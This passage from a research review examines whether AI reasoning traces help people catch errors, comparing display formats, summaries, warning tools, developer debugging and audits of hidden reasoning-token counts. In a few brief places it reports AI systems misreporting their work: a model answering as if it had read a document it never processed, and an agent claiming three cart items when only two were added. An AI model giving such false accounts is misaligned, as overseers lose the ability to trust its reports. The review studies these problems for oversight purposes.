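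The paper links missed errors to agreement with the verdict, and people did report far fewer errors when the verdict was correct. But the table suggests that a wrong verdict mainly made people more likely to report errors, whether or not there were any. They reported errors in 27% of clean reasoning when the verdict was wrong, but in only 4% when it was right. After subtracting these false alarms, their detection rate for contradictions was 51 percentage points with correct verdicts and 55 with wrong ones. For missing steps, the rates were 27 and 21. So people who saw a wrong verdict were hardly any better at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. The AI checkers that Yeadon and colleagues tested on physics solutions were similarly influenced by the final answer.

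Tone had a smaller effect. When the reasoning included words like "definitely" and "obviously", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it included words like "might" and "perhaps". Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include reasoning without errors, because the average for flawed examples alone is about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have prevented some false reports of errors as well as some correct ones.

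This experiment shows which flaws are hard to see, but not whether reading the reasoning is better than not reading it, because every participant saw some reasoning. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, wrote the original reasoning under instructions to be coherent and skip nothing, so it was much tidier than a typical raw trace. The researchers also asked participants directly whether there was an error. People aren't asked this in ordinary use, so they probably notice fewer errors.

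### Why does reasoning persuade people?

One explanation is fluency, or how easy a text is to take in. When a text reads smoothly, people tend to feel that they have understood it, and they may credit themselves with the model's apparent competence. In the LSAT experiment, participants who found the chat more interesting and exciting also overestimated their scores more. Trust didn't predict overestimation once Fernandes and colleagues took this enjoyment into account. They measured enjoyment after the task and did not vary it, so it may not be the cause. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also found that people rated a restructured version of the reasoning as easier and more useful than the ordinary version, but were no better at judging whether answers were correct.

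Another explanation is that a justification, which gives reasons for only one conclusion, may persuade people even if they never weigh those reasons. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read post-hoc explanations, which were written only to defend the answer, accepted the most wrong answers. In the hiring experiment, three reasons were no more convincing than one. If participants had been carefully assessing the arguments, the number would probably have mattered at least a little. They seem instead to have treated any sensible reasoning as a sign that the AI was competent.

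Reading also takes effort, and people may decide that checking isn't worth it. One participant in the LSAT experiment called the full traces "so incredibly long", and another told the AI to "dumb it down". About 35% of people with full traces mostly let the AI choose for them, compared with about 28% of people with summaries. Only about a fifth of the full-trace group worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. Yet the three groups reported nearly the same workload, which would make sense if many people skimmed.

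Effort can't be the full explanation, because the texts in the hiring experiment were short and still increased agreement. Making people think before they see the AI's view isn't enough either, since Chen and colleagues required that. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment with 398 people, reached a similar result with a chatbot that users had to engage with before it would help. These users found about as many flaws in its text as users of an ordinary chatbot did, but when they found one, they identified the kind of flaw correctly more often (90.4% compared with 78.1%).

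These explanations can all be true at once. A long trace may discourage checking, and its fluent style may reassure people who skim it. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary length, tone and the balance of arguments independently while keeping the model and answers the same. None of the four experiments does all of this.

### Do experts benefit more?

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public working on unfamiliar tasks. Experts can check the reasoning against what they know, and the best evidence of a benefit comes from them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone and others received advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who received a step-by-step explanation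 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Part of that advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the explanations still helped. When they kept only the cases where the advice was equally good in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations and 89.6% without, and the difference was no longer significant. This comparison leaves out many cases, so it could easily miss a real but modest benefit.

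The explanations did not make the radiologists better at rejecting bad advice, though the paper's abstract suggests that they did. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the shorter output. These figures are rough because GPT-4 made only four or five mistakes in each format. But the high-school graduates also accepted about the same share of wrong answers whether or not they saw the raw traces.

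A third group of radiologists received a list of five possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. When the first suggestion and its explanation were both wrong, these radiologists followed it 80.0% of the time, even though the list reminded them of alternatives, as a two-sided explanation does. A ranked list gives reasons for every option but may give no reason to doubt the first. If two-sided explanations do help, it may be because they include reasons an answer could be wrong, not because they mention other possibilities.

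Results elsewhere are mixed. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, and a model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. The effect is large, but the study was tiny, and explanations often reveal the model's answer, so people can do better by adopting a good answer without examining the reasoning. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. When the suggestions were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and adding the model's chain of thought didn't restore it.

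Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too, though experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

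Supporting evidence can mislead experts as well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians an AI's answers together with the medical sources it cited. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. The numbers are small and the study tested citations rather than reasoning traces, but the danger is probably similar, because a trace can also look like evidence for a wrong answer.

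### How ordinary use differs from the experiments

The AI was wrong about half the time in the science and LSAT experiments. That gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study, but few people would keep using such an unreliable assistant. A more reliable one could make people careless. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones. A highly accurate model may have the same effect over months, which is another way f could rise as models improve.

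Participants also had little chance to check anything. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't solve the problems, and expected the session to take about 20 minutes, or less than three minutes per problem. At work, people can run the code, look up the regulation or repeat the calculation. Reasoning might then be useful because it shows them what to check, even if nobody can judge it by reading alone. Fernandes and colleagues propose testing this by comparing questions that people can verify in one click with questions that they can't.

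Most people also choose whether to read the reasoning, which apps often hide until the user clicks on it. People who click may already suspect a mistake, so they could get more out of the reasoning than the average participant in Fernandes and colleagues' study, where everyone had to look at it whether or not they were interested. The researchers left out click-to-view reasoning to keep the design simple.

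Someone who reads the same model's traces every day and later finds out which answers were wrong might also learn to recognize warning signs. Confusing traces could be one such sign if they tend to come with wrong answers, as they did slightly more often than not among the high-school graduates. Neither experiment tested this kind of learning, because the hiring experiment gave no feedback between rounds and each participant in the moral-judgement experiment saw only one example.

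These questions will be hard to settle by observing people outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studies how people scrutinize answers in real conversations with language models, points out that chat records show what a user types next but rarely what the user believes or does afterward. A user who spots a mistake in the reasoning and closes the window leaves the same record as one who accepts the answer and goes back to work.

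## Which ways of presenting reasoning make errors easier to find?

Researchers can measure whether readers notice a mistake by planting one and asking where it is. Experiments of this kind in 2025 and 2026 suggest that mistakes are easier to find when the reasoning is split into short steps that a reader can check one at a time. Long raw traces exhaust readers, and summaries are easier to read but may leave out the mistake. Readers don't always find the most mistakes with the format they like best.

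### Noticing an error and locating it

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved each problem six times, each time under a different instruction. One instruction was to think step by step, which produced plain text, and another was to write a plan and then carry it out. The explanations averaged fewer than four steps, far shorter than a typical raw trace.

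The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats. They then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. For each solution, participants named the faulty step, answered "no error" or said they couldn't tell. Two measures matter most here:

- *Location accuracy* covers flawed solutions for which the participant named a step. It is the share of those judgements that named the right step.
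- The *false-alarm rate* covers correct solutions. It is the share for which the participant named a faulty step or couldn't tell.

| Format | Votes for most helpful, out of 50 | Planted errors noticed | Location accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
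| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer, no reasoning requested | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then execution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Template from similar problems | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

Participants noticed more than 90% of the planted errors in every format, probably in part because they were told to look for one. The formats differed much more in how often participants could say where the error was. Even when we include those who named no step, participants located 21 of 24 errors in plain text and 12 of 24 in the plans.

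A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of errors could explain some of it. Each of these two formats had only six flawed solutions, so a few awkwardly placed errors would lower the figure. A plan may also give readers two reasonable places to point to, if a false premise appears in the plan and again when the model carries it out. The difference in false alarms is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to three judgements.

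Knowing where an error is matters most to someone who has to repair the reasoning, such as a programmer. Someone who only wants to accept or reject the answer needs to notice errors without raising false alarms, and false alarms matter more as models improve, because more of the answers are correct. In the earlier example, the model is right 90% of the time, a correct answer saves an hour, and a wrong one wastes five. At these rates, readers who rejected every answer whose reasoning they doubted would save 0.79 hours per answer with plain text and 0.71 with a plan, before counting the time spent reading. The plans would save less time because readers would reject more correct answers, even though they missed one fewer error.

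### What people prefer and what helps them

The plan was the most popular format by only two votes, which is weak evidence that people generally prefer structure. Participants' answers about finding errors are more informative. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain text and six chose the plan. When asked which format best showed where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose the smaller questions, ten chose plain text and five chose the plan.

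Participants therefore had a fairly good idea of which formats helped them locate errors, but their overall favourite reflected something else. A company may choose a better display by asking users which one helped them find a mistake than by asking which one they like. Measuring how well users find errors is safer still, because the format with smaller questions also had the highest false-alarm rate. Participants were least inclined to verify the plan and most inclined to verify the direct answer.

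Structure can help when it doesn't change the reasoning itself. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 American undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four displays: ordinary text, text shown one step at a time, lines resembling computer code, or a diagram with arrows between the quantities. All four displays were based on the same solutions, which had four to seven steps.

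| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Located the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The gains in accuracy over ordinary text were statistically significant, but the reductions in time were not. The accuracy gains seem to conflict with the success of plain text in the other experiment. But Lim and colleagues changed the instructions to GPT-5, which changed the content and wording of the solutions as well as their layout, so their result may reflect how GPT-5 writes plans more than how people read them.

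The diagrams may also explain little of the students' gains. All three interactive displays listed the problem's key numbers beside the reasoning and gave each quantity its own colour, which makes a miscopied number easy to spot. Text with these aids improved students' ability to locate errors about two thirds as much as the diagram did.

The experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms. Each student saw nine flawed solutions and one correct one, so a student who marked every solution as flawed would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any display. A display that only made students more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement.

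### When the trace is too long to read

A raw trace can be hundreds of times longer than these solutions. Chen and colleagues rewrote Gemini's reasoning for the hiring experiment because they found the original "excessively long".

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared raw traces with tidier texts by asking people to rate reasoning about simple questions on a list of facts. Four groups of 25 people each saw one kind of text: DeepSeek R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations, or traces that a rule-based program had built to be correct. The paper's introduction gives the total as 125 people, but its method section and the longer version, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2026), give 100.

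| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Raw R1 trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Rule-based trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw traces had the worst ratings for clarity and effort, but when Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on each kind of text, three of the models answered most accurately after training on the raw traces. A developer therefore has no reason to expect the best training text to suit readers too, and can give them a different one.

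These ratings don't show which text is best for catching mistakes, because nobody had to find any. Text can also be easy to read and still mislead people, as the post-hoc explanations misled the high-school graduates.

An overview on top of the trace can reduce the effort of reading it while keeping the detail. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide an R1 trace into phases, such as defining the problem, trying a first solution and checking it. Each phase starts as a one-sentence summary, which the reader can open to see the original text. The tool has two layouts, expanding boxes and a timeline.

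Eighteen people used both layouts (boxes and a timeline) and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. They described the model's strategy better with either layout (a median of 1.5 points out of 2) than with the raw text (a median of 1), which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". On a scale from 0 to 100, the median reported workload was 12.5 for the boxes, 15 for the timeline and 20.5 for the raw text, although only the difference between the boxes and the raw text was significant.

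Other results were less favourable to the tool:

- Participants' estimates of how much of the trace was checking were typically off by 0.3 percentage points with the tool and 14.6 with raw text, but the tool displayed the percentages.
- Thirteen people correctly identified where the model became confident when they used the boxes. Eleven did so with raw text, and only eight with the timeline.
- They took about as long with the tool as without it.
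- They were no better at judging the answer. Seventeen of the 18 were right with raw text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline.

Seventeen of the 18 participants still preferred one of the tool's layouts, which is reasonable for someone who wants to understand the model's approach with less effort. But this preference doesn't show that the tool helps people catch wrong answers. The problems were too easy to test that, since almost everyone got them right whichever format they used.

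### What a summary can leave out

A summary can be accurate and still hide a mistake. The faulty trace from the jacket problem was "20% of 80 is 16. 80 + 16 = 96." If this were summarized as "Took 20% of the sale price and added it back," a careful reader could object that the shop took the 20% off the original price. "Used the discount to work out the original price" is also a fair description of what the model was trying to do, but it omits the faulty step, so the reader couldn't find the error from it.

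Readers may not notice when steps are missing. Bhambri and colleagues' raters scored the summaries much higher than the raw traces for having no major gaps, even though the instructions limited each summary to under 100 words. In the moral-judgement experiment, missing steps were also the flaw people noticed least. So although people often catch a faulty step, they will usually miss the gap if a summarizer drops it.

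In the closest direct test of this concern, by Palod and colleagues, people judged 57.5% of R1's answers correctly with a summary, about three percentage points fewer than with the raw trace. That difference could easily be due to chance. A stronger test would be to plant errors in long traces, check which ones still appear in the summaries, and measure whether people find more of them with the summary or the raw trace.

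Until someone tests this, the sensible choice is a summary that links each line to the passage of reasoning it describes, as in ReTrace. A reader who doubts a line can then check the original, unless the provider returns only the summary.

### Automatic warnings

Links help only if the reader knows which line to check. For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues first asked nine experienced users what made reasoning traces hard to check. Several found them too long or couldn't connect conclusions to premises, especially where the model corrected itself or changed direction. One wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors.

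ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. For example, if a trace subtracts 1992 from 2025 to find how long ago the Hubble Space Telescope launched, the subtraction is valid but the launch year should be 1990. The tool can flag the year and show that the final figure depends on it. In interviews, 16 users found the tool helpful for locating errors and their causes.

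Warnings also bring false alarms. To miss fewer errors, ReasonDiag flags a factual claim if its search finds conflicting sources or no sources. It shows the evidence beside the flag so that the user can overrule the warning. This makes sense for an auditor, but someone with a quick question may start ignoring the flags.

Park and colleagues asked AI models to check reasoning for missing steps. With a general request to find errors, the checkers caught 31% of the gaps. With a list of the possible kinds of error, they caught 79% but raised false alarms on 20% of the flawless reasoning. A request aimed specifically at missing steps raised detection to 90% and false alarms to 50%. Telling a checker what kinds of flaw to look for seems to be an easy way to catch more errors, though too narrow a request can produce many more false alarms. Human readers might benefit from the same list, but the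 experiment didn't test this.

A display can also let people act on the errors they find. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that arranges the model's reasoning as a hierarchy of topics. Users can edit the hierarchy to remove a bad assumption or add a missing consideration. In a study with 16 people, users could quickly interrupt a mistaken line of reasoning and steer the model elsewhere.

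### Timing and statements of confidence

Many apps hide the reasoning behind a button. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether this matters by showing 68 people answers to factual questions. One group saw the reasoning immediately, another saw it after a short delay, and a third could open it with a button. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, respectively, and neither acceptance nor trust differed significantly between them. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

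A single sentence about confidence had a clearer influence on whether people accepted an answer. The researchers ended some of the reasoning with a statement such as "I am confident in my reasoning", and some with an admission of doubt. People accepted 96% of answers after a confident statement, 91% without any statement and 84% after an admission of doubt, although the statements had no connection to whether the reasoning was sound. The 12-point difference between confidence and doubt was larger than the effect of planting a flaw in the reasoning, which reduced acceptance by eight points, from 94% to 86%.

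That eight-point drop may not be an improvement, because a reader who rejects an answer over flawed reasoning can end up rejecting a correct answer. In the paper's example, the reasoning places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that Miami isn't on the West Coast.

Participants asked for statements of confidence, which could be valuable if they matched the model's real accuracy. If they don't match, a display would be better without them. Summarizers can also add such statements by accident. One of ReTrace's summaries says that repeated arithmetic about the price of a wallet "rigorously verified" the answer, a judgement the reader should make.

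### Asking for the reader's view first

Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, makes people stop and think before they see the AI's view, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier evidence that cognitive forcing reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do. The hiring experiment can't show how much difference deciding first makes, because every participant had to do it.

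Cognitive forcing doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three versions of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those who most need a prompt to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the versions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would tend to remove them.

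Making answers easier to check may be more practical than demanding more effort from users. *AI Watchdog* also reviews five earlier experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem. This could explain why coloured numbers helped the mathematics students and why a 2,600-token trace helps a shopper so little. An app could keep its routine display short and easy to check, and ask for the user's own answer first only when a mistake would be serious. For example, it could ask a doctor to choose a dose before showing its suggestion.

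## What do developers and paying customers use reasoning traces for?

Developers who build software on a model more often read its reasoning to find out why an output was wrong, so that they can change their instructions to get better outputs in future, whereas a doctor usually reads it to judge one answer. Many developers say that traces help them do this, but experiments so far have mostly tested better displays and fuller records, rather than whether seeing the reasoning helps. Customers also have a financial interest in the trace because they pay for all of it, including the parts that the provider hides.

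### What developers say they do with traces

In May 2025, Google replaced the full reasoning traces in AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini models, with summaries. Developers objected in *Massive Regression*, a long thread on Google's AI forum, and a Google representative asked them what they had used the full traces for. Their answers are self-reports from people who chose to post, many of whom were angry.

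The most common use was finding where the model had misread a request. One developer said the model begins by breaking the request into goals, so a misunderstanding can be obvious within a paragraph. Another said they "extremely often" saw wrong assumptions in the trace that a better prompt would have prevented. Some arose because the developer had left out crucial context, and they often weren't apparent from the final answer.

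In a more serious case, one developer in *Massive Regression* had seen traces in which the model never processed a document, followed by answers written as if it had found the document. Someone who read only the answer could discover this by checking the answer against the document, but a reader of the trace could see it at once.

Developers of agents (models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser) used traces to tune the whole process. One wanted to confirm that the model followed custom instructions in every response. Another read the reasoning to decide what to keep in a long conversation, because thousands of tokens about abandoned attempts can distract the model later.

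Several people valued traces because they contained blunt criticism of their work that was missing from the polite answer. One looked for lines like "The user is clearly wrong here, but it's better to remain polite". Others used traces to learn about their own code or to get ideas sooner. One developer would ask for 200 candidates, a rating of each and a top ten, and could start working from the list in the trace within seconds. With summaries instead of the full trace, getting a useful answer could take five minutes.

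The thread is good evidence that these uses exist, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much time they save. Some posters believed that Gemini's answers had got worse in the same update, which may have affected their view of the summaries. Most people probably read traces much less than these posters do. When Pang and colleagues asked 16 regular chatbot users, 11 said they rarely or never read the reasoning, and one said they always did. Professional developers may not read everything either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of the text that agents write about their own work, cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents instead of reviewing them fully.

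### From a wrong decision to a tested fix

An invented case shows how a developer might use a trace. An online shop builds an agent to handle refund requests, and the agent's instructions include "Customers may return items within 30 days." On 5 April, a customer asks to return a kettle that she ordered on 1 March and received on 12 March, and the agent declines. The shop counts the 30 days from delivery, so she had until 11 April and should have received a refund.

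The developer first opens the log of tool calls, which shows that the agent looked up the order, received both dates and called the function that declines a request. Every tool worked, but the log doesn't show why the agent declined the request. It may have counted from the order date, misread the delivery date, made an arithmetic mistake or decided that kettles are not returnable.

The trace narrows down the possibilities. It reads, "30-day window. Ordered 1 March, so it closed on 31 March. Today is 5 April. Decline." When the developer changes the instruction to "within 30 days of delivery" and reruns the same request, the agent approves the refund.

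The developer could have found the same fix without the trace by testing each explanation in turn, but the trace saved that work by supplying a good first guess. The developer still needs the log, because an agent's text can be wrong about what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent ordering food reported that it had added three items to the cart. The browser showed two, but the participant believed the text. Comparing the trace with the log can itself reveal the fault. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) compared agents' written thoughts with their actions and found that a single mismatch can cause a failure.

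The developer needs the retest to confirm the diagnosis, because the agent might have declined for a reason it never wrote down, such as a sample refusal elsewhere in its instructions. In that case, the new wording might have changed nothing. The developer can also test the diagnosis more directly by restoring the old instruction and moving the order date to 10 March. If the agent was counting from the order date, it should now approve the refund, because the window would run until 9 April. A third test should use an item delivered on 20 February, which the agent should still refuse to refund, to check that it doesn't now approve everything.

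A single successful retest can be luck, because a model may behave differently each time it runs. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this with agents doing simulated office work for an online shop. The researchers took 62 failed runs, returned each to a randomly chosen step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue from there. Although nobody had fixed anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, including all five attempts for three of the 62 failures. A developer should therefore run the old instruction as many times as the new one and compare the success rates.

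One of Canale and Soulis's cases shows that a plausible diagnosis can fail to fix the problem. An agent had handled a late delivery but sent the customer a faulty email. Canale and Soulis asked each of 13 AI models to replace one action in the run. Nine rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five out of five attempts, compared with one out of five with the original email. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five attempts. Without that change, it had succeeded in three out of five attempts from the same step.

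The choice of test matters too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. In the refund case, a developer who tested only items ordered and delivered on the same day would miss the fault.

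### Does the reasoning help people locate failures?

The most informative experiment would give developers the same failures to debug and show the reasoning to only half of the developers. The closest studies varied something other than whether developers could see the reasoning.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts identified the step that caused each run to fail and the part of the system responsible for it. The researchers then gave AI models varying amounts of each run's record and asked them to do the same.

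| Record available | Identified the responsible part | Identified the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Without task and system details | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The improvement from 17% to 30% is large, but it came from information about what each part of the system had received and how the system worked. All four versions included what the agents wrote. The result is a good reason to save complete records, but it doesn't show how much reasoning would add to them. Most developers of an agent already have access to its inputs. The experts' first judgements about the decisive step agreed only moderately, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable alternatives.

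Records without reasoning can be useful. In the *ReplayRCA* experiment, models diagnosed an agent's failures from its instructions, its actions and the results of those actions. The best model raised the agent's success rate by 51 percentage points by replacing one action. The agent often failed because it overlooked a fact, for example by not reading a memo, which is easy to see in a list of the files it opened. A misread instruction might be harder to diagnose without the reasoning.

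Experiments with people have mostly compared ways of displaying traces. *AgentStepper* (2026), for example, tested a debugger that lets developers pause an agent, inspect each step and see what it changed in the code. People who used the debugger identified the bug in six of ten attempts, compared with two of twelve for people with ordinary logs, and were less frustrated. The paper calls the difference on each of the two bugs statistically significant, but only three of five people with the debugger and one of six with logs identified each bug, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a third task, which tested understanding of an agent's behaviour, the two groups scored almost the same (medians of 67% and 64%).

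The debugger succeeded on one bug because it showed the actual changes to the files after each step. A tool had reported changing the code when it hadn't, and users could see that there were no changes. The agent's reasoning could not have been as useful, because the agent had received the same false report.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) also found that people located errors in coding agents' work more accurately and quickly with a visual display than with the agents' ordinary output. The study had 20 participants, and again both groups could see a record of the run.

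Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had less encouraging results with an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company found the agent's record of its steps long and repetitive, and missed small errors that had large effects. On a question about the price of aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study with 12 people, this interface helped participants find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display.

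Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. The high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' study may have made a similar mistake when they accepted nearly every answer whose reasoning they found helpful. Developers have an advantage over both groups because they often start from an output they know is wrong and need the trace only to suggest a cause.

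Software can point readers to suspicious steps, but it raises many false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag, a tool that marks possible errors in a trace, on 13 traces in which people had labelled the faulty sentences. It caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. A simpler method, which asked GPT-5 about each sentence, caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Despite the false alarms, one user found the source of a wrong calculation among 97 steps with ReasonDiag. The model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands column but then did not reduce the digit.

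### Interrupting and editing the reasoning

Some developers in the Google thread wanted to read the reasoning in time to prevent mistakes. One complained that without it, they couldn't tell that the model had misunderstood them "until it's too late", and then used more tokens to fix the mistake.

Pang and colleagues tested Hippo, the tool that arranges reasoning in a hierarchy, by asking 16 people to work through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. Participants used both Hippo and a plain-text version of the reasoning, which they could also edit, and rated each on a seven-point scale.

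| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Satisfaction with the final response | 5.50 | 6.06 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in satisfaction was not. Dilemmas like these have no correct answer, so the study couldn't measure whether editing made the responses more accurate.

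When people could edit plain text, only four of the 16 added their own experiences or opinions. One explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Hippo found the points where the model was guessing about the user and turned them into questions. People answered those questions but rarely made other changes. A model might therefore provide much of the same benefit by asking a few good questions before it starts, even if the user never sees its reasoning.

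Interrupting a model can also cause errors. *SteerSearch* (2026) split questions that require several searches into parts and gave them to a model one at a time while it was working. Models trained only on complete questions did worse when the questions arrived in parts. A model has to switch to the new goal without losing the useful evidence it has already found, and it may need specific training to do so.

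AI supervisors can also struggle to decide when to intervene. In another part of their experiment, Canale and Soulis had models watch an agent and replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the agent's success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but by only 31 points when it watched the same runs live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. Three other models showed no clear gap between the two tasks, so the problem may affect only some supervisors.

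Steering a model's reasoning is safer if the user can return to the original conversation. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) describes a prototype that allows this. In its example, a user asks for the "brother animal" of a fox, and the reasoning includes the possibility that the question comes from a children's book. The user marks that passage as a good lead, and the program starts a second version of the conversation from there. The user can then compare the two versions and go back to the first if the hint made things worse.

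### Paying for tokens that customers can't count

Sun and colleagues report that in May 2025, prices for hidden reasoning ranged from $15 per million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro to $600 for OpenAI's o1-pro. At the ratios of hidden to visible tokens they measured in OpenAI's models, at least 96% of the output charge is for text the customer never sees.

When the reasoning is hidden, customers have to trust the provider's count of the tokens used. One developer in the Google thread complained that hiding the reasoning "removes all accountability and auditing". Customers can't reliably estimate the count themselves. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the length of DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and the networks' estimates were within 25% of the true length less than 30% of the time.

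Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, proposed a way for an independent auditor to check the count while the reasoning stays almost entirely hidden. It has four steps:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The provider turns each token's numbers into a hash, a short code that changes if the numbers change. It combines these codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code remains. The auditor receives this final code, which commits the provider to a particular set of tokens.
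3. The auditor asks for the numbers behind a random sample of tokens, along with the intermediate codes needed to recalculate the final one. If the result doesn't match, the provider has changed something.
4. Two small neural networks check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This step is meant to catch a provider that pads real reasoning with filler.

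If the audit fails on every block it tries, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the original text.

The researchers tested CoIn on DeepSeek R1 traces that they had padded themselves. It detected up to 94.7% of the padded traces when the padding was three times as long as the real reasoning, which would quadruple the bill for reasoning. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1%. The network that checks relevance also rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes passages that don't contribute to the answer. And the audit works only if the provider cooperates.

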